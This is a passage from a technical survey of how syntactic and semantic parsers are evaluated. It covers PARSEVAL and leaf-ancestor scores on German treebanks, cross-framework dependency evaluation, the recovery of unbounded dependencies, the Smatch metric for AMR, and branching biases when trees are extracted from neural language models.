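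Sampson and Babarczy argue that the leaf-ancestor rankings better fit a linguist's sense of good and bad parsing. They rely on their own intuition, supported by discussion of examples, and explicitly reject putting the matter to a vote among more people. Few readers would disagree with them about the misplaced *of*, but other cases are less clear. In *her husband was lying on the kitchen floor, police said*, the parser added a node at the top of the tree and made the two clauses equals, whereas the gold standard puts one inside the other. An error at the top changes the path of every word, so the leaf-ancestor score was only 0.627, compared with 0.727 for labelled brackets. Sampson and Babarczy concede that this heavier penalty could be seen as a bias, though they cite a commentator who thought such errors do more damage in practice.

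Their experiment used a single annotation scheme, so it did not test whether the metric can compare two schemes. Kübler and colleagues show that the metric is still biased towards deep trees, though less than PARSEVAL is. Paths in TüBa-D/Z are longer than in TIGER, so one edit changes a smaller share of each path. In the dog and telescope example, the score is 0.902 in the TIGER style and 0.938 in the TüBa-D/Z style, while the bracket scores differ by more than 20 points.

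Dependencies avoid the problem of depth, but converting trees to dependencies can lose information or introduce errors. Rehbein and van Genabith tested their conversion program on the gold trees. They removed the labels for grammatical functions such as subject, used the program to predict the heads, and compared the result with a conversion that used the labels. The two agreed on 99.65% of entries for TIGER and 99.13% for TüBa-D/Z. This is good evidence that the program works on correct trees, but a parser's faulty trees may be harder to convert.

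Some information is discarded deliberately. In 23 TIGER sentences and 29 TüBa-D/Z sentences, the parser got every dependency right but had imperfect PARSEVAL and leaf-ancestor scores, mostly because it had left out a node such as the one around a proper name. TIGER's trees allow branches to cross when a phrase is separated from the word it modifies. The parser couldn't represent crossing branches, so before training, Rehbein and van Genabith moved such phrases higher up the tree. According to Kübler and colleagues, this discards information about what a modifier applies to.

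Kübler and Rehbein, who were on opposite sides of the dispute, then worked with Maier and Yannick Versley on the finer comparison in *How to Compare Treebanks*. They trained three parsers on 25,005 sentences from each treebank, tested them on 2,000 more, and used a more detailed conversion that kept grammatical functions. The scores below are for BitPar, LoPar and the Stanford parser, in that order.

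| Metric | Trained on TIGER | Trained on TüBa-D/Z |
|---|---|---|
| PARSEVAL F1 | 74.0, 75.2, 77.3 | 83.4, 84.6, 88.5 |
| Leaf-ancestor (%) | 90.9, 91.3, 92.4 | 91.5, 91.8, 93.6 |
| Dependencies with labels | 78.8, 80.5, 81.6 | 71.3, 72.8, 75.9 |
| Dependencies without labels | 83.0, 84.5, 85.6 | 81.7, 83.4, 86.8 |

PARSEVAL again favours TüBa-D/Z, by 9 to 11 points, and labelled dependencies again favour TIGER. But without labels the two treebanks score nearly the same, and the Stanford parser does slightly better with TüBa-D/Z. Rehbein and van Genabith had found a seven-point lead for TIGER without using grammatical functions. Their entries included each word's part of speech, so tagging mistakes counted as errors, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence that PARSEVAL exaggerates TüBa-D/Z's advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that TIGER is better.

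Kübler and colleagues also checked by hand how the parsers handled 200 sentences with difficult constructions. German often moves a relative clause to the end of the sentence, away from its noun. The parsers trained on TIGER analysed 19 or 20 of 41 such clauses correctly, and those trained on TüBa-D/Z at most 3. For prepositional phrases that belonged to a noun, BitPar and LoPar got 15 and 14 of 60 right when trained on TüBa-D/Z, but only 9 each when trained on TIGER. Which treebank is easier to parse depends partly on the construction, which a single score can't show.

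### A common tree for several schemes

Dependency scores also vary with the annotation scheme, because schemes disagree about which word is the head. In *arrive on Sunday*, one scheme makes *arrive* the head of *on* and *on* the head of *Sunday*. Another makes *arrive* the head of *Sunday* and *Sunday* the head of *on*. A parser that reproduces one analysis perfectly scores zero on these two words when it is graded against the other.

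Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, in *Evaluating Dependency Parsing*, designed a metric that allows for such differences. It works in three steps:

1. Convert every dependency tree into a tree of phrases labelled with grammatical functions. This removes the direction of the links, so both analyses of *on Sunday* become the same two-word phrase.
2. For each sentence, combine the gold standards of the different schemes into one tree that keeps only what they share. If one scheme groups *have worked* within *would have worked* and another groups *would have*, the common tree keeps the three words flat.
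3. Count the edits that turn the parser's tree into the common tree, and ignore any that its own gold standard would also need. Divide the rest by the number of nodes in the two trees together, and subtract the result from 1.

Because of the third step, a parser loses no points for either reproducing or omitting the peculiarities of the scheme it learned. Like the 1991 erasures, the metric is therefore a weak test of any structure on which the schemes disagree.

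Tsarfaty and colleagues converted the Penn Treebank into dependencies in five ways and trained the same parser, MaltParser, on each. One conversion tended to make function words such as *on* the heads, and another tended to make content words such as *Sunday* the heads. The parser trained on the first got 87.93% of labelled links right against its own gold standard and 60.22% against the second's. On the new metric, with a common gold standard, the two parsers scored 92.66% and 92.67%. Much of this similarity came from the new distance measure, which gave them 92.39% and 92.66% even against their own gold standards.

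In one case, the ranking changed. MaltParser had seemed to do better with the converter's default settings (88.20%) than with an older set (86.44%). Against the common gold standard, it scored higher with the older settings (93.24%) than with the defaults (92.78%), a small but statistically significant difference. With a second parser, MSTParser, the default settings stayed ahead.

*Cross-Framework Evaluation for Statistical Parsing*, a follow-up by Tsarfaty, Nivre and Andersson, extended the method to parsers that output constituents. They observe that researchers have traditionally scored each kind of parser with measures "designed to fit their representation types", so the scores can't be compared. For English, researchers usually converted constituents into dependencies, and the constituent parsers then scored higher. Tsarfaty and colleagues found the same lead using a common gold standard,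 which showed that it was not a by-product of the conversion. Their two constituent parsers scored 92.27% and 92.64% with labels, and their two dependency parsers scored 90.88% and 90.49%. For Swedish, which had no automatic converter, they made the first such comparison, and the dependency parsers scored higher, with 82.25% and 81.21% against 78.61% for constituent parsing.

The method works only if every tree specifies grammatical functions, its phrases do not cross, and the division of the text into words is known in advance. It also needs a gold standard in each scheme for the same sentences. Tsarfaty and colleagues could produce these gold standards automatically from the Penn Treebank, but TIGER and TüBa-D/Z contain sentences from different newspapers. In *Why is it so difficult to compare treebanks?*, Rehbein and van Genabith had 100 TüBa-D/Z sentences annotated by hand in both schemes,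 and found that the comparison was still not straightforward.

A comparison between German and English can't use the same sentences. The best available substitute is a single annotation scheme for many languages, such as Universal Dependencies. Nivre and Fang argue in *Universal Dependency Evaluation* that even with a shared scheme, the usual dependency scores are biased towards languages that express grammar with separate words instead of endings. Each separate word adds a link to the total, just as each topological field in TüBa-D/Z adds a bracket.

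## What high average scores hid about long-distance grammatical links

A parser's score on a test set pools all the brackets or dependencies that the metric counts, so the common kinds dominate. A parser can fail on a rare construction every time and lose very little of its score. PARSEVAL made this worse for one family of constructions because it deleted the marks that treebanks use to record them.

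### A verb and its missing object

The object comes straight after the verb in *I wrote the paper*, but in *the paper which I wrote*, nothing follows *wrote*, and a reader still understands that the paper is what I wrote. Linguists call the empty position after the verb a gap. The link between *wrote* and *paper* is an unbounded dependency, because any number of clauses can come between the two words, as in *the paper which she said he thought I wrote*.

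The Penn Treebank marks the gap with a null category called a trace, which carries the same number as the phrase that belongs there. Simplified, the phrase looks like this before and after the 1991 erasures:

    With the trace:      ((the paper) (which-1 (I (wrote trace-1))))
    After the erasures:  ((the paper) (which (I wrote)))

A parser can match every bracket in the second line without identifying what I wrote. *Revisiting Absence with Symptoms that *T* Show up Decades Later* (2024) notes that researchers on constituent parsing have typically removed null elements before they start, so most parsers were never trained to do this.

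One version of the parser in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, by Michael Collins (1997), was an exception because it did output traces. Collins scored them separately and found that the parser recovered 90.1% of the 436 traces in the test section. But 342 of those were gaps in subject position that leave the word order unchanged, and the parser recovered 98.2% of them. It recovered 60.6% of the other 94, which spanned longer distances.

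F1 barely reflected a parser's ability to find gaps. *Parser Showdown at the Wall Street Corral* (Kummerfeld, Hall and colleagues, 2012) reported an F1 of 87.66% for the version of Collins's model that handled traces and 87.62% for the version before it.

### Scoring relations instead of brackets

PARSEVAL's creators had looked for what all grammars shared. In the late 1990s, Carroll, Briscoe and Sanfilippo, in *Parser Evaluation*, started from the information that a parser ought to extract. They printed the output of three parsers for *John tried to open the window*: a bracketed tree, a list of relations, and a string of words tagged with their functions. Translating one format into another would throw information away whenever the target was less informative. They therefore proposed an independent notation, a list of grammatical relations between heads and their dependents. For *Paul intends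 to leave IBM*, the list is:

    subj(intend, Paul)
    xcomp(to, intend, leave)
    subj(leave, Paul)
    dobj(leave, IBM)

An xcomp is a clause that completes a verb and has no subject of its own. Paul is the subject of both verbs. A strict dependency tree allows each word only one head, so it would omit one of these links, and brackets around *to leave IBM* don't show who is leaving. The notation can also record a word's underlying role. In *Paul was employed by IBM*, Paul is the grammatical subject, but the entry subj(employ, Paul, obj) also shows that he is the one employed. The notation can also represent an unpronounced subject, as in the Italian *arrivai in ritardo*, "(I) arrived late".

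In their follow-up, *Corpus Annotation for Parser Evaluation*, Carroll and colleagues marked up 500 sentences this way and scored a parser on each relation separately.

| Relation | Share of all relations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All relations | 100% | 75.1 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Subjects | 21.2% | 83.6 | 87.9 | 85.7 |
| Direct objects | 8.4% | 86.3 | 84.3 | 85.3 |
| Modifying clauses with their own subject | 3.5% | 67.4 | 48.1 | 56.1 |
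| Indirect objects | 3.1% | 41.7 | 64.6 | 50.7 |

The scheme counts *into the box* in *put the tools into the box* as an indirect object. Most of the phrases the parser labelled as indirect objects were something else. The overall score of 75.1 does not show that the parser was fairly dependable on subjects but close to useless on indirect objects.

This metric also allows somewhat for what parsers can output. The relations form a hierarchy, so that a parser with incomplete information about syntax can return a general relation when it can't identify the specific one. When scoring the 500 sentences, Carroll and colleagues accepted a plain "subject" or "modifier" in place of the exact type. They listed these relaxations and expected to remove them soon.

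### Seven constructions and five parsers

By 2009 the best parsers scored over 90% on PARSEVAL when tested on the Penn Treebank. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) doubted that these scores meant parsing was nearly solved, and in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation* they built a test out of unbounded dependencies alone. They collected about 100 sentences for each of seven constructions and kept 80 of each for testing, 560 in all. The questions came from a question-answering competition. The other sentences came from the Penn Treebank, where the researchers searched for traces and checked the candidates by hand. They annotated only the unbounded dependencies, as grammatical relations. For *the fragment that he carries with him*, the gold standard is dobj(carries, fragment).

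They tested five parsers. C&C and Enju use grammars that represent these links directly. The Stanford parser is typical of the many treebank parsers that ignore traces. The DCU system adds long-distance links to the output of such a parser. RASP's hand-written grammar lacks information about which verbs need an object. The table gives the percentage of dependencies each parser recovered with its standard model.

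| Construction | Enju | C&C | Stanford | DCU | RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the instrument that measures depth* | 82.1 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| *I heard what she said* | 76.2 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 17.9 |
| *the paper I wrote* | 65.9 | 62.6 | 1.1 | 41.8 | 1.1 |
| *the paper which I wrote* | 47.3 | 59.3 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| *Mary saw and Susan bought the book* | 47.1 | 49.4 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 34.5 |
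| *What did you eat?* | 32.5 | 27.5 | 41.2 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| *the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters* | 32.9 | 22.4 | 10.6 | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| All dependencies | 54.4 | 53.6 | 38.1 | 35.7 | 25.3 |

The Stanford parser did nearly as well as the specialised parsers when the gap was in subject position, as in *the instrument that measures depth*, where the noun and verb are in their usual order with only a pronoun between them. But in *the paper I wrote*, a parser has to detect that *wrote* lacks an object, and the Stanford parser did this only about once in ninety cases.

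Some low scores reflect the model used rather than a limit of the grammar. C&C came with a second model designed for questions, which raised its score on questions from 27.5% to 81.2% and its overall score to 59.7%.

### What counted as a correct answer

The parsers used different names for relations and different conventions for heads, so Rimell and colleagues matched most of the output by hand. They required the right two words and a label precise enough to tell a subject from an object, but were otherwise lenient. In one sentence, DCU linked *buckets* to *placed* only as a "relative modifier", which is too vague. But it also linked *buckets* to *which*, and *which* to *placed* as its object, so the researchers combined these two links and counted the answer as correct. This leniency relied on judgement, but it makes differences in notation an unlikely cause of the low scores. Such differences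 had greatly reduced the precision of XTAG and the New York parser under PARSEVAL.

Rimell and colleagues still excluded dependency parsers because of their output format. These parsers return only local links, and it would be "non-trivial" to infer from a series of them whether a parser had represented a long-distance link correctly.

The test also measures only recall. As Rimell and colleagues point out, a program that returned every pair of words with every possible label would score 100%. They assumed that each parser was running in its standard mode and that its developers had already measured its precision on a full corpus. Measuring precision on unbounded dependencies would have required counting the false ones in each parser's output. Their assumption is reasonable for ready-made parsers but less safe for a system tuned to the test.

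The scores also reflect some difficulties unrelated to gaps. In the sentences set aside for development, C&C made 59 errors on 174 dependencies. Rimell and colleagues traced 24 of them to a wrong grammatical category for a word, such as treating a verb that needs an object as one that doesn't. Another 21 were ordinary attachment mistakes. In a sentence about *buckets of water from the spring which he poured* into a boiler, C&C correctly found that *poured* lacked an object but linked it to the spring instead of the buckets. The other 14 came from complicated errors in the surrounding parse.

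### Are they too rare to matter?

Each of these constructions is fairly uncommon, but if they occur independently, over 10% of sentences contain at least one. Rimell and colleagues counted how many sentences contained each construction in the parts of the Penn Treebank they examined. Relative clauses with a subject gap appeared in 7.4% of sentences, and subjects of embedded clauses in 0.4%. Phrases like *the paper I wrote* appeared in 2.8%, *the paper which I wrote* in 1.4%, *what she said* in 1.3%, and *Mary saw and Susan bought the book* in 1.2%.

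Unbounded dependencies make up a fraction of one percent of all links. Suppose that one sentence in ten contains an unbounded dependency and that the average sentence has 20 links. A parser that missed every unbounded dependency would then lose only half a percentage point. This would happen even with a dependency metric that kept the traces, so the information PARSEVAL erases explains only part of the problem. Averaging would have hidden most of it anyway, which is a general weakness of summary scores and not a sign that anyone fitted this metric to a parser.

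Rimell and colleagues grant that these constructions will never contribute much to an overall score, but argue that some users need them handled correctly anyway. If a program mistakes the object question *What do frogs eat?* for a subject question and replies "Herons", the answer is useless to the person who asked, however rare object questions are.

Comparing 54% with 90% still requires some care, because the seven constructions are a deliberately difficult sample, while the 90% covers every bracket in ordinary newspaper text. The gap means that bracketing accuracy was poor evidence about who did what to whom in sentences like these, not that PARSEVAL overstated bracketing accuracy.

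### Later parsers

Nivre, Rimell and colleagues tested two dependency parsers on the same sentences in 2010, using simple rules to infer the long-distance links from the local ones. MSTParser recovered 49.7% of the long-distance links and MaltParser 48.0%. Both were well ahead of the Stanford parser and not far behind C&C and Enju, whose grammars were built for the task. The parsers' output therefore contained much of the information needed to find these links, even though its local format had made the parsers hard to score.

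*End-to-end Graph-based TAG Parsing with Neural Networks* (Kasai, Frank and colleagues, 2018) replaced the manual matching with an automatic conversion. Its neural parser got 91.89% of labelled links right on the standard test, a record for its type of grammar, and recovered 64.9% of the unbounded dependencies. It found 72.5% of the links in phrases like *the paper which I wrote*, but fewer than half of those involving embedded subjects or shared objects.

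Kasai and colleagues' conversion adds links to the parser's output, and a test that measures only recall can't show whether those links are wrong. They therefore also applied the conversion to a test that penalises wrong answers, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another on grammatical grounds. F1 on that test rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, so the extra links were probably sound.

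More recent studies sometimes break scores down by link length. In *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (2025), error rates stay below 20% for links of fewer than 20 words, then climb steeply in some systems beyond 30 words in French and 40 in English. Such breakdowns are useful, but they are a poor substitute for a test of unbounded dependencies, because they would put nearly all the dependencies in the 2009 sentences among the easy cases. The average distance between head and dependent in those sentences ranged from 3.4 to 7.0 words, depending on the construction, and the longest was 23.

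Researchers also continue to use a single F1 score as general evidence of quality. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) needed models that assign realistic probabilities to the competing parses of a sentence. The study scored each model's most probable parses against the Penn Treebank, got average F1 scores between 0.850 and 0.923, and concluded that the models could probably estimate parse probabilities well. The scores are encouraging, but they depend only on which parse ranked first. Two models that chose the same top parses would get the same F1 even if one gave the second parse a probability of 49% and the other gave it 1%.

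### When the output is a graph of meaning

Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) represents a sentence as a graph rather than a tree. The nodes are concepts and the links are roles, so *paper* can be the thing written and also play a part in another clause. A long-distance link is no harder to represent than a local one. The usual metric, Smatch, splits the two graphs being compared into triples, such as (write, thing written, paper). It searches for the pairing of nodes that makes the most triples match, then computes F1 over the triples.

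Recent AMR parsers reach Smatch scores of 0.82 to 0.84. Human annotators have scored 0.71 to 0.83, depending on the text and their experience, so the parsers appear to match people. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *Better Smatch = Better Parser?*, checked this by having an experienced annotator read the graphs of two such parsers, built on the language models BART and T5. The annotator judged 800 graphs, half from a mainly news benchmark and half from *The Little Prince*. A graph passed if it misrepresented the sentence only slightly or not at all. On the news benchmark, 62% of each parser's graphs passed. On *The Little Prince*, 69% passed for T5 and 58% for BART.

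In one sentence of *The Little Prince*, the narrator asks the reader to imagine his amazement when an odd little voice woke him. A parser produced a graph that left out the waking and described the voice itself as amazing. The graph scored 0.88, above the human range, but the annotator rejected it. Two graphs for another sentence scored only 0.20 because they used a more general sense of *look* than the gold standard did, but the annotator accepted both.

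Opitz and Frank then tested whether any of the available metrics could distinguish acceptable graphs from unacceptable ones. They ranked the graphs in each corpus by score and compared the median ranks of the two groups. Ranking by the annotator's labels separated the groups by 233 places for *The Little Prince* and 234 for the news texts. Smatch separated them by 42 and 35 places, and the best metric, a variant designed for the study, by 48 and 57. The metrics did better at choosing between two graphs for the same sentence, agreeing with the annotator in 63% to 76% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. They also almost always ranked an older, much weaker parser below the other two. Smatch seems adequate for detecting large differences in quality but not for judging whether a strong parser's output is good enough.

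The percentages of acceptable graphs are less certain than the comparison of metrics. Opitz and Frank had only one annotator, and they chose sentences on which the two parsers disagreed. Sentences that are easy for both parsers are probably underrepresented, in which case the parsers produce acceptable graphs more often than the reported 58% to 69%.

As with the German treebanks, the result depends on the unit being counted. On the news benchmark, BART led T5 by two points when Smatch pooled all the triples, but the two tied when each sentence counted equally. *The bird sings* has three triples and *Jon Bon Jovi sings* has eight, because AMR spells out the parts of a name. Names are mostly easy to get right, but in the pooled score the triples for Jon Bon Jovi's name count for more than those for his singing.

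Smatch remains the most widely used metric for AMR parsers. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) criticizes it for the same reason critics gave for PARSEVAL, that a single total gives little insight into what went wrong. Users also can't tell from the total which graphs to trust. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, estimated how uncertain six parsers were about each sentence by comparing the alternative graphs each parser produced. They then measured how much the average quality rose when they discarded the most uncertain cases, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is ideal. Two parsers with nearly equal Smatch scores, 0.837 and 0.836, differed only slightly on this scale, at 0.183 and 0.154. The best of the six reached only 0.265, which matters more in practice because it means this way of spotting bad graphs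 works poorly for all of them.

In *Scoring Both Directions*, Dan (2026) tested what Smatch responds to, using a related kind of meaning graph that a hand-written English grammar produces. Dan replaced the name of every predicate in the gold graphs with a nonsense string, and the resulting graphs scored 79.2. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, scored 79.0 for its own graphs of the same sentences, although it had named 74% of the predicates exactly. The grammar's parser scored 94.3, but it had an advantage because the gold graphs came from the same grammar. On a metric that matches predicates by name, the nonsense graphs scored 0, Opus 65.5 and the parser 91.0.

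## Turning a network's numbers into trees

A parser outputs a tree or a graph, but a language model outputs only probabilities for words, so anyone who wants to score its grammar must first build a tree from its activations. Hewitt and Manning did this with a probe trained on a treebank. Another method takes one number per word from the network and lets an algorithm cut the sentence at the highest numbers. Researchers score the resulting tree by the F1 of its unlabelled brackets and treat a high score as a sign that the network found grammatical structure by itself. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, showed that part of the score comes from the algorithm.

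### Cutting at the highest number

*Ordered Neurons* (2018) took its numbers from a modified LSTM, a type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory. Components called forget gates control how much of that memory the network erases at each word. Each word's number is the amount erased when the network reads it, which should be greater when a larger constituent has just ended.

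The algorithm finds the word with the highest number and cuts the sentence just before it. If that word comes first, the algorithm cuts just after it instead. It then treats each part in the same way until only single words are left. Take these invented numbers for a sentence from Dyer and colleagues:

    some 0.3   trees 0.2   grow 0.9   branches 0.4   leftwards 0.5

*Grow* has the highest number, so the first cut separates *some trees* from *grow branches leftwards*. In the second part, *grow* still has the highest number and now comes first, so the algorithm splits it off alone. The result is ((some trees) (grow (branches leftwards))).

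Whatever the numbers are, the algorithm can't produce the tree ((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards)), in which *leftwards* describes how the trees grow branches. The tree's first cut falls before *grow*, so *grow* must have the highest number. The algorithm's next cut then isolates *grow*, which prevents it from being paired with *branches*. In general, the algorithm can't produce any tree whose brackets contain the sequence ")((", ignoring brackets around single words.

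Five words have 14 possible binary trees (trees in which every constituent has exactly two parts), and this is the only one the algorithm misses. For a sentence of *n* words, the number of reachable trees is

    a(n) = 2a(n−1) + the sum of a(k−1) × a(n−k) for k from 3 to n−1

with a(1) = a(2) = 1. The first term covers trees that split off the first or the last word, and the sum covers cuts before word *k* in the middle. (The formula printed in the paper starts at k = 2, which counts some trees twice and would give three trees for three words, when only two exist.) For five words this gives 2 × 5 + 1 + 2 = 13. The share of trees within reach falls to 48% at ten words and about 10% at twenty, and it tends to zero.

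### How much the algorithm adds

The algorithm also favours right-branching trees, in which each word splits off from everything after it, as in (some (trees (grow (branches leftwards)))). In a three-word sentence, the first word splits off if the highest number is on the first or second word, so the tree branches right. It branches left only if the highest number is on the third word. Random numbers therefore produce right-branching trees two thirds of the time, compared with half the time if trees were drawn uniformly.

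English branches mostly to the right, so this bias raises scores. Dyer and colleagues measured it with random numbers, then with an LSTM that had no special design for syntax. They also ran the algorithm's mirror image, which cuts after the word with the highest number and favours left-branching trees. The table gives F1 on 7,422 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to ten words and on the standard Penn Treebank test set. The last row comes from *Ordered Neurons*, and Dyer and colleagues used that paper's evaluation setup.

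| Source of the trees | Short sentences | Standard test set |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly drawn binary trees | 33.7 | 18.3 |
| Random numbers, original algorithm | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| Random numbers, mirror image | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| LSTM, original algorithm | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| LSTM, mirror image | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| Purely right-branching trees | 56.6 | 39.8 |

On short sentences, the LSTM's score drops by almost 14 points when the algorithm's direction is reversed, while the score for random numbers drops by only 6. The algorithm's bias therefore probably explains only part of the LSTM's drop. If heavy erasing at a word means that a constituent ended just before it, the reversed algorithm puts the boundary on the wrong side of the word, which would also lower the LSTM's score.

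The last row is just as important for interpreting the LSTM's score, because 60.1 is far above what random numbers get but only 3.5 points above a fixed shape that requires no network. The modified LSTM scored somewhat higher on short sentences, at 65.1, but on the standard test set its 47.7 was nearly the same as the ordinary LSTM's 47.0.

### Repairs, and a bias added on purpose

Attaching the numbers to words makes some binary trees unreachable, because each cut leaves the highest-scoring word inside one of the two new parts, where it also determines the next cut. Dyer and colleagues suggest scoring the gaps between words, or every possible span of words, since either change makes all binary trees reachable.

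The number for a gap is usually called a syntactic distance. Du, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Better Language Modeling*, explain how to compute it from a known binary tree. Every word starts at 1, and each constituent gets a number one higher than the larger of its two parts. For the tree that was out of reach, the four gaps get these distances:

    some  2  trees  4  grow  2  branches  3  leftwards

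Cutting at 4, then at 3, and then at the two remaining gaps recovers the original tree. Once the algorithm has cut at a gap, that gap lies outside both parts and can't affect later cuts.

Dyer and colleagues saw no obvious quantity in an ordinary network that could serve as a gap score. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, tried the difference between neighbouring words' activations, or between their patterns of attention over the sentence. The best of their eight language models, XLNet-base, scored 40.1 on the standard test set, compared with 39.4 for right-branching trees and about 20 for an untrained XLNet. Training had clearly added relevant information to the network, but the extracted trees were hardly better overall than trees of a fixed shape.

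Kim and colleagues then openly added a right-branching bias by raising the distances near the start of the sentence. XLNet's score rose eight points to 48.3, and the share of verb phrases it recovered rose from 26% to 50%. They concluded that the models had not properly captured the right-branching nature of English, at least as far as their method could detect. If the bias had been hidden in the algorithm, readers could have mistaken the gain for something the network had learned.

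Replacing the algorithm doesn't remove every bias, because the choice of what to measure in the network can introduce bias too. In *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) reversed the word order of English, which turns its right-branching trees into left-branching ones. A neutral method should score the same on both versions. Given random numbers, the original algorithm scored 3.22 points higher on normal English, and the algorithm of Kim and colleagues scored 0.03 points higher. A third algorithm, MART, had a gap of 10.70 points. But when Li and colleagues gave Kim's near-neutral algorithm random attention weights that covered only the preceding words, as GPT-2's do, the gap was 7.27 points.

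Whether such a bias is a defect depends on the aim. Dyer and colleagues accept language-specific biases in work that only seeks better parsers. They object to them in work on how a learner, such as a child, could discover structure from words alone, because that explanation must work for languages that branch either way. On a Japanese treebank, for example, *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) lists an F1 of 29.4 for left-branching trees and 9.8 for right-branching ones. Dyer and colleagues would also accept a directional bias in a model of learning if someone specified how the learner gets the direction from its language. Their complaint is about comparing systems built for different aims in one table.

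*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017), which introduced the algorithm, also defends it by arguing that right-branching trees already encode "a significant fact about English structure", so a system that learns without a treebank can be somewhat successful without beating them. This argument is fair for a system that starts with no preference for either branching direction, but weaker for this algorithm, which has part of that fact built in.

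Treebanks can also help a supposedly unsupervised system through tuning. Kim and colleagues used annotated trees to choose the layer and the measure of difference. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) examined several systems tuned on 1,700 annotated sentences. An ordinary supervised parser trained on 50 annotated sentences, with 5 more for tuning, beat all of them.

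### A gold standard made binary

Algorithms of this kind always return binary trees, so they lose precision on the Penn Treebank's flat phrases, as the XTAG grammar did. According to *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019), even the best possible binary trees reach an F1 of only 84.3 on the standard test set.

Merrill, Khazan and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Syntactic Representations in Neural Stacks*, avoided this ceiling by changing the gold standard. They scored their algorithm against unlabelled, binarised versions of the treebank's trees because, they explain, it produces unlabelled binary trees. They studied an LSTM with a stack, a memory that adds and removes items at the top. Each word's number was how strongly the network pushed an item onto the stack.

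This conversion to binary trees is openly declared, and it is sensible if the question is how close a binary tree can come to the annotation. But it adds brackets to the gold standard that no annotator drew. In a flat phrase such as *your personal computer*, the usual right-branching conversion groups *personal computer*. A parser that makes the same grouping then gets a point, and one that groups *your personal* makes an error, although the treebank annotates neither grouping.

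### Why one baseline scores both 13.1 and 39.8

Merrill and colleagues' best network scored 31.2, and purely right-branching trees scored 13.1. On the same section of the treebank, *Ordered Neurons* reports 39.8 for right-branching trees. The two papers' scores don't measure the same thing, so the stack network's lower number doesn't mean it did worse than the right-branching trees in *Ordered Neurons*.

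Most of the difference comes from punctuation, above all the full stop. A right-branching tree puts the last item of a sentence inside every constituent of two or more items. The treebank attaches the full stop at the top, outside the verb phrase:

    Gold standard:    ((The dog) (chased (a cat)) .)
    Right-branching:  (The (dog (chased (a (cat .)))))

Here only the bracket around the whole sentence matches, so precision is 1/5, recall is 1/4 and F1 is 22%. Without the full stop, *chased a cat* and *a cat* also match, so precision and recall are both 3/4 and F1 is 75%.

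Merrill and colleagues took their gold standard from Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, whose right-branching baseline was 16.5. Kim and colleagues point out that Htut's group kept punctuation and that removing it favours right-branching trees. *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* confirms that *Ordered Neurons* discarded it. The other baselines in the two papers support this explanation:

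| Tree shape | Htut and colleagues (punctuation kept) | *Ordered Neurons* (punctuation removed) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| Balanced | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Left-branching | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| Right-branching | 16.5 | 39.8 |

Binarising the gold standard would affect the score of every tree shape, but only the right-branching score changes by more than about four points. On sentences of up to ten words, where both papers used text without punctuation, Htut and colleagues also report a high right-branching score of 61.7.

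The example trees that Merrill and colleagues print include full stops, so the same cause applies to their figure of 13.1, but it doesn't explain why that figure is 3.4 points below the 16.5. They suspected a difference in data processing or implementation, and nothing in either paper confirms or rules that out.

Merrill and colleagues treat a network's lead over right-branching trees as a measure of how much syntax its numbers encode, but when punctuation is kept, this baseline scores below random trees. The score of 31.2 is still about ten points above Htut and colleagues' random trees. But a second stack network, which Merrill and colleagues describe as slightly better than the baseline, scored only 16.0, and random trees might well have matched that.

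The problem also affects how good a single parser looks. Htut and colleagues tested PRPN, the language model for which the algorithm was invented, and it scored 37.4, which was 21 points above right-branching trees. *Ordered Neurons* repeats the 37.4 next to its own right-branching baseline of 39.8, so the same parser appears worse than the baseline. *StructFormer* (2020) reports the same two numbers.

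*Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) surveyed about twenty papers on learning grammar without a treebank and found that almost no two used the same setup. It also compared its own system, URNNG, with a tuned PRPN in two ways. PRPN scored slightly higher on the original trees with punctuation ignored (41.2 against 40.7), but URNNG scored higher on binarised trees with punctuation included (52.4 against 49.0).

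### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

PARSEVAL erased punctuation, and researchers are still working out the consequences of doing so. *Punctuation-aware treebank tree binarization* (2025) shows that dropping punctuation before making a tree binary can create right-branching structure that the original annotation lacks, and offers a conversion that keeps the punctuation in place. *Representing and Parsing Korean Constituency Structure at Different Levels of Granularity* (2026), a study of supervised parsers, reports that its best parser scores 84.61 on EVALB, which normalises punctuation, and 82.02 on jp-evalb, which retains it.

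Newer systems can avoid the decoding bias by scoring spans. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019) introduced DIORA, which fills in a chart of scores for all spans and finds the binary tree with the highest total. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) also builds a chart.

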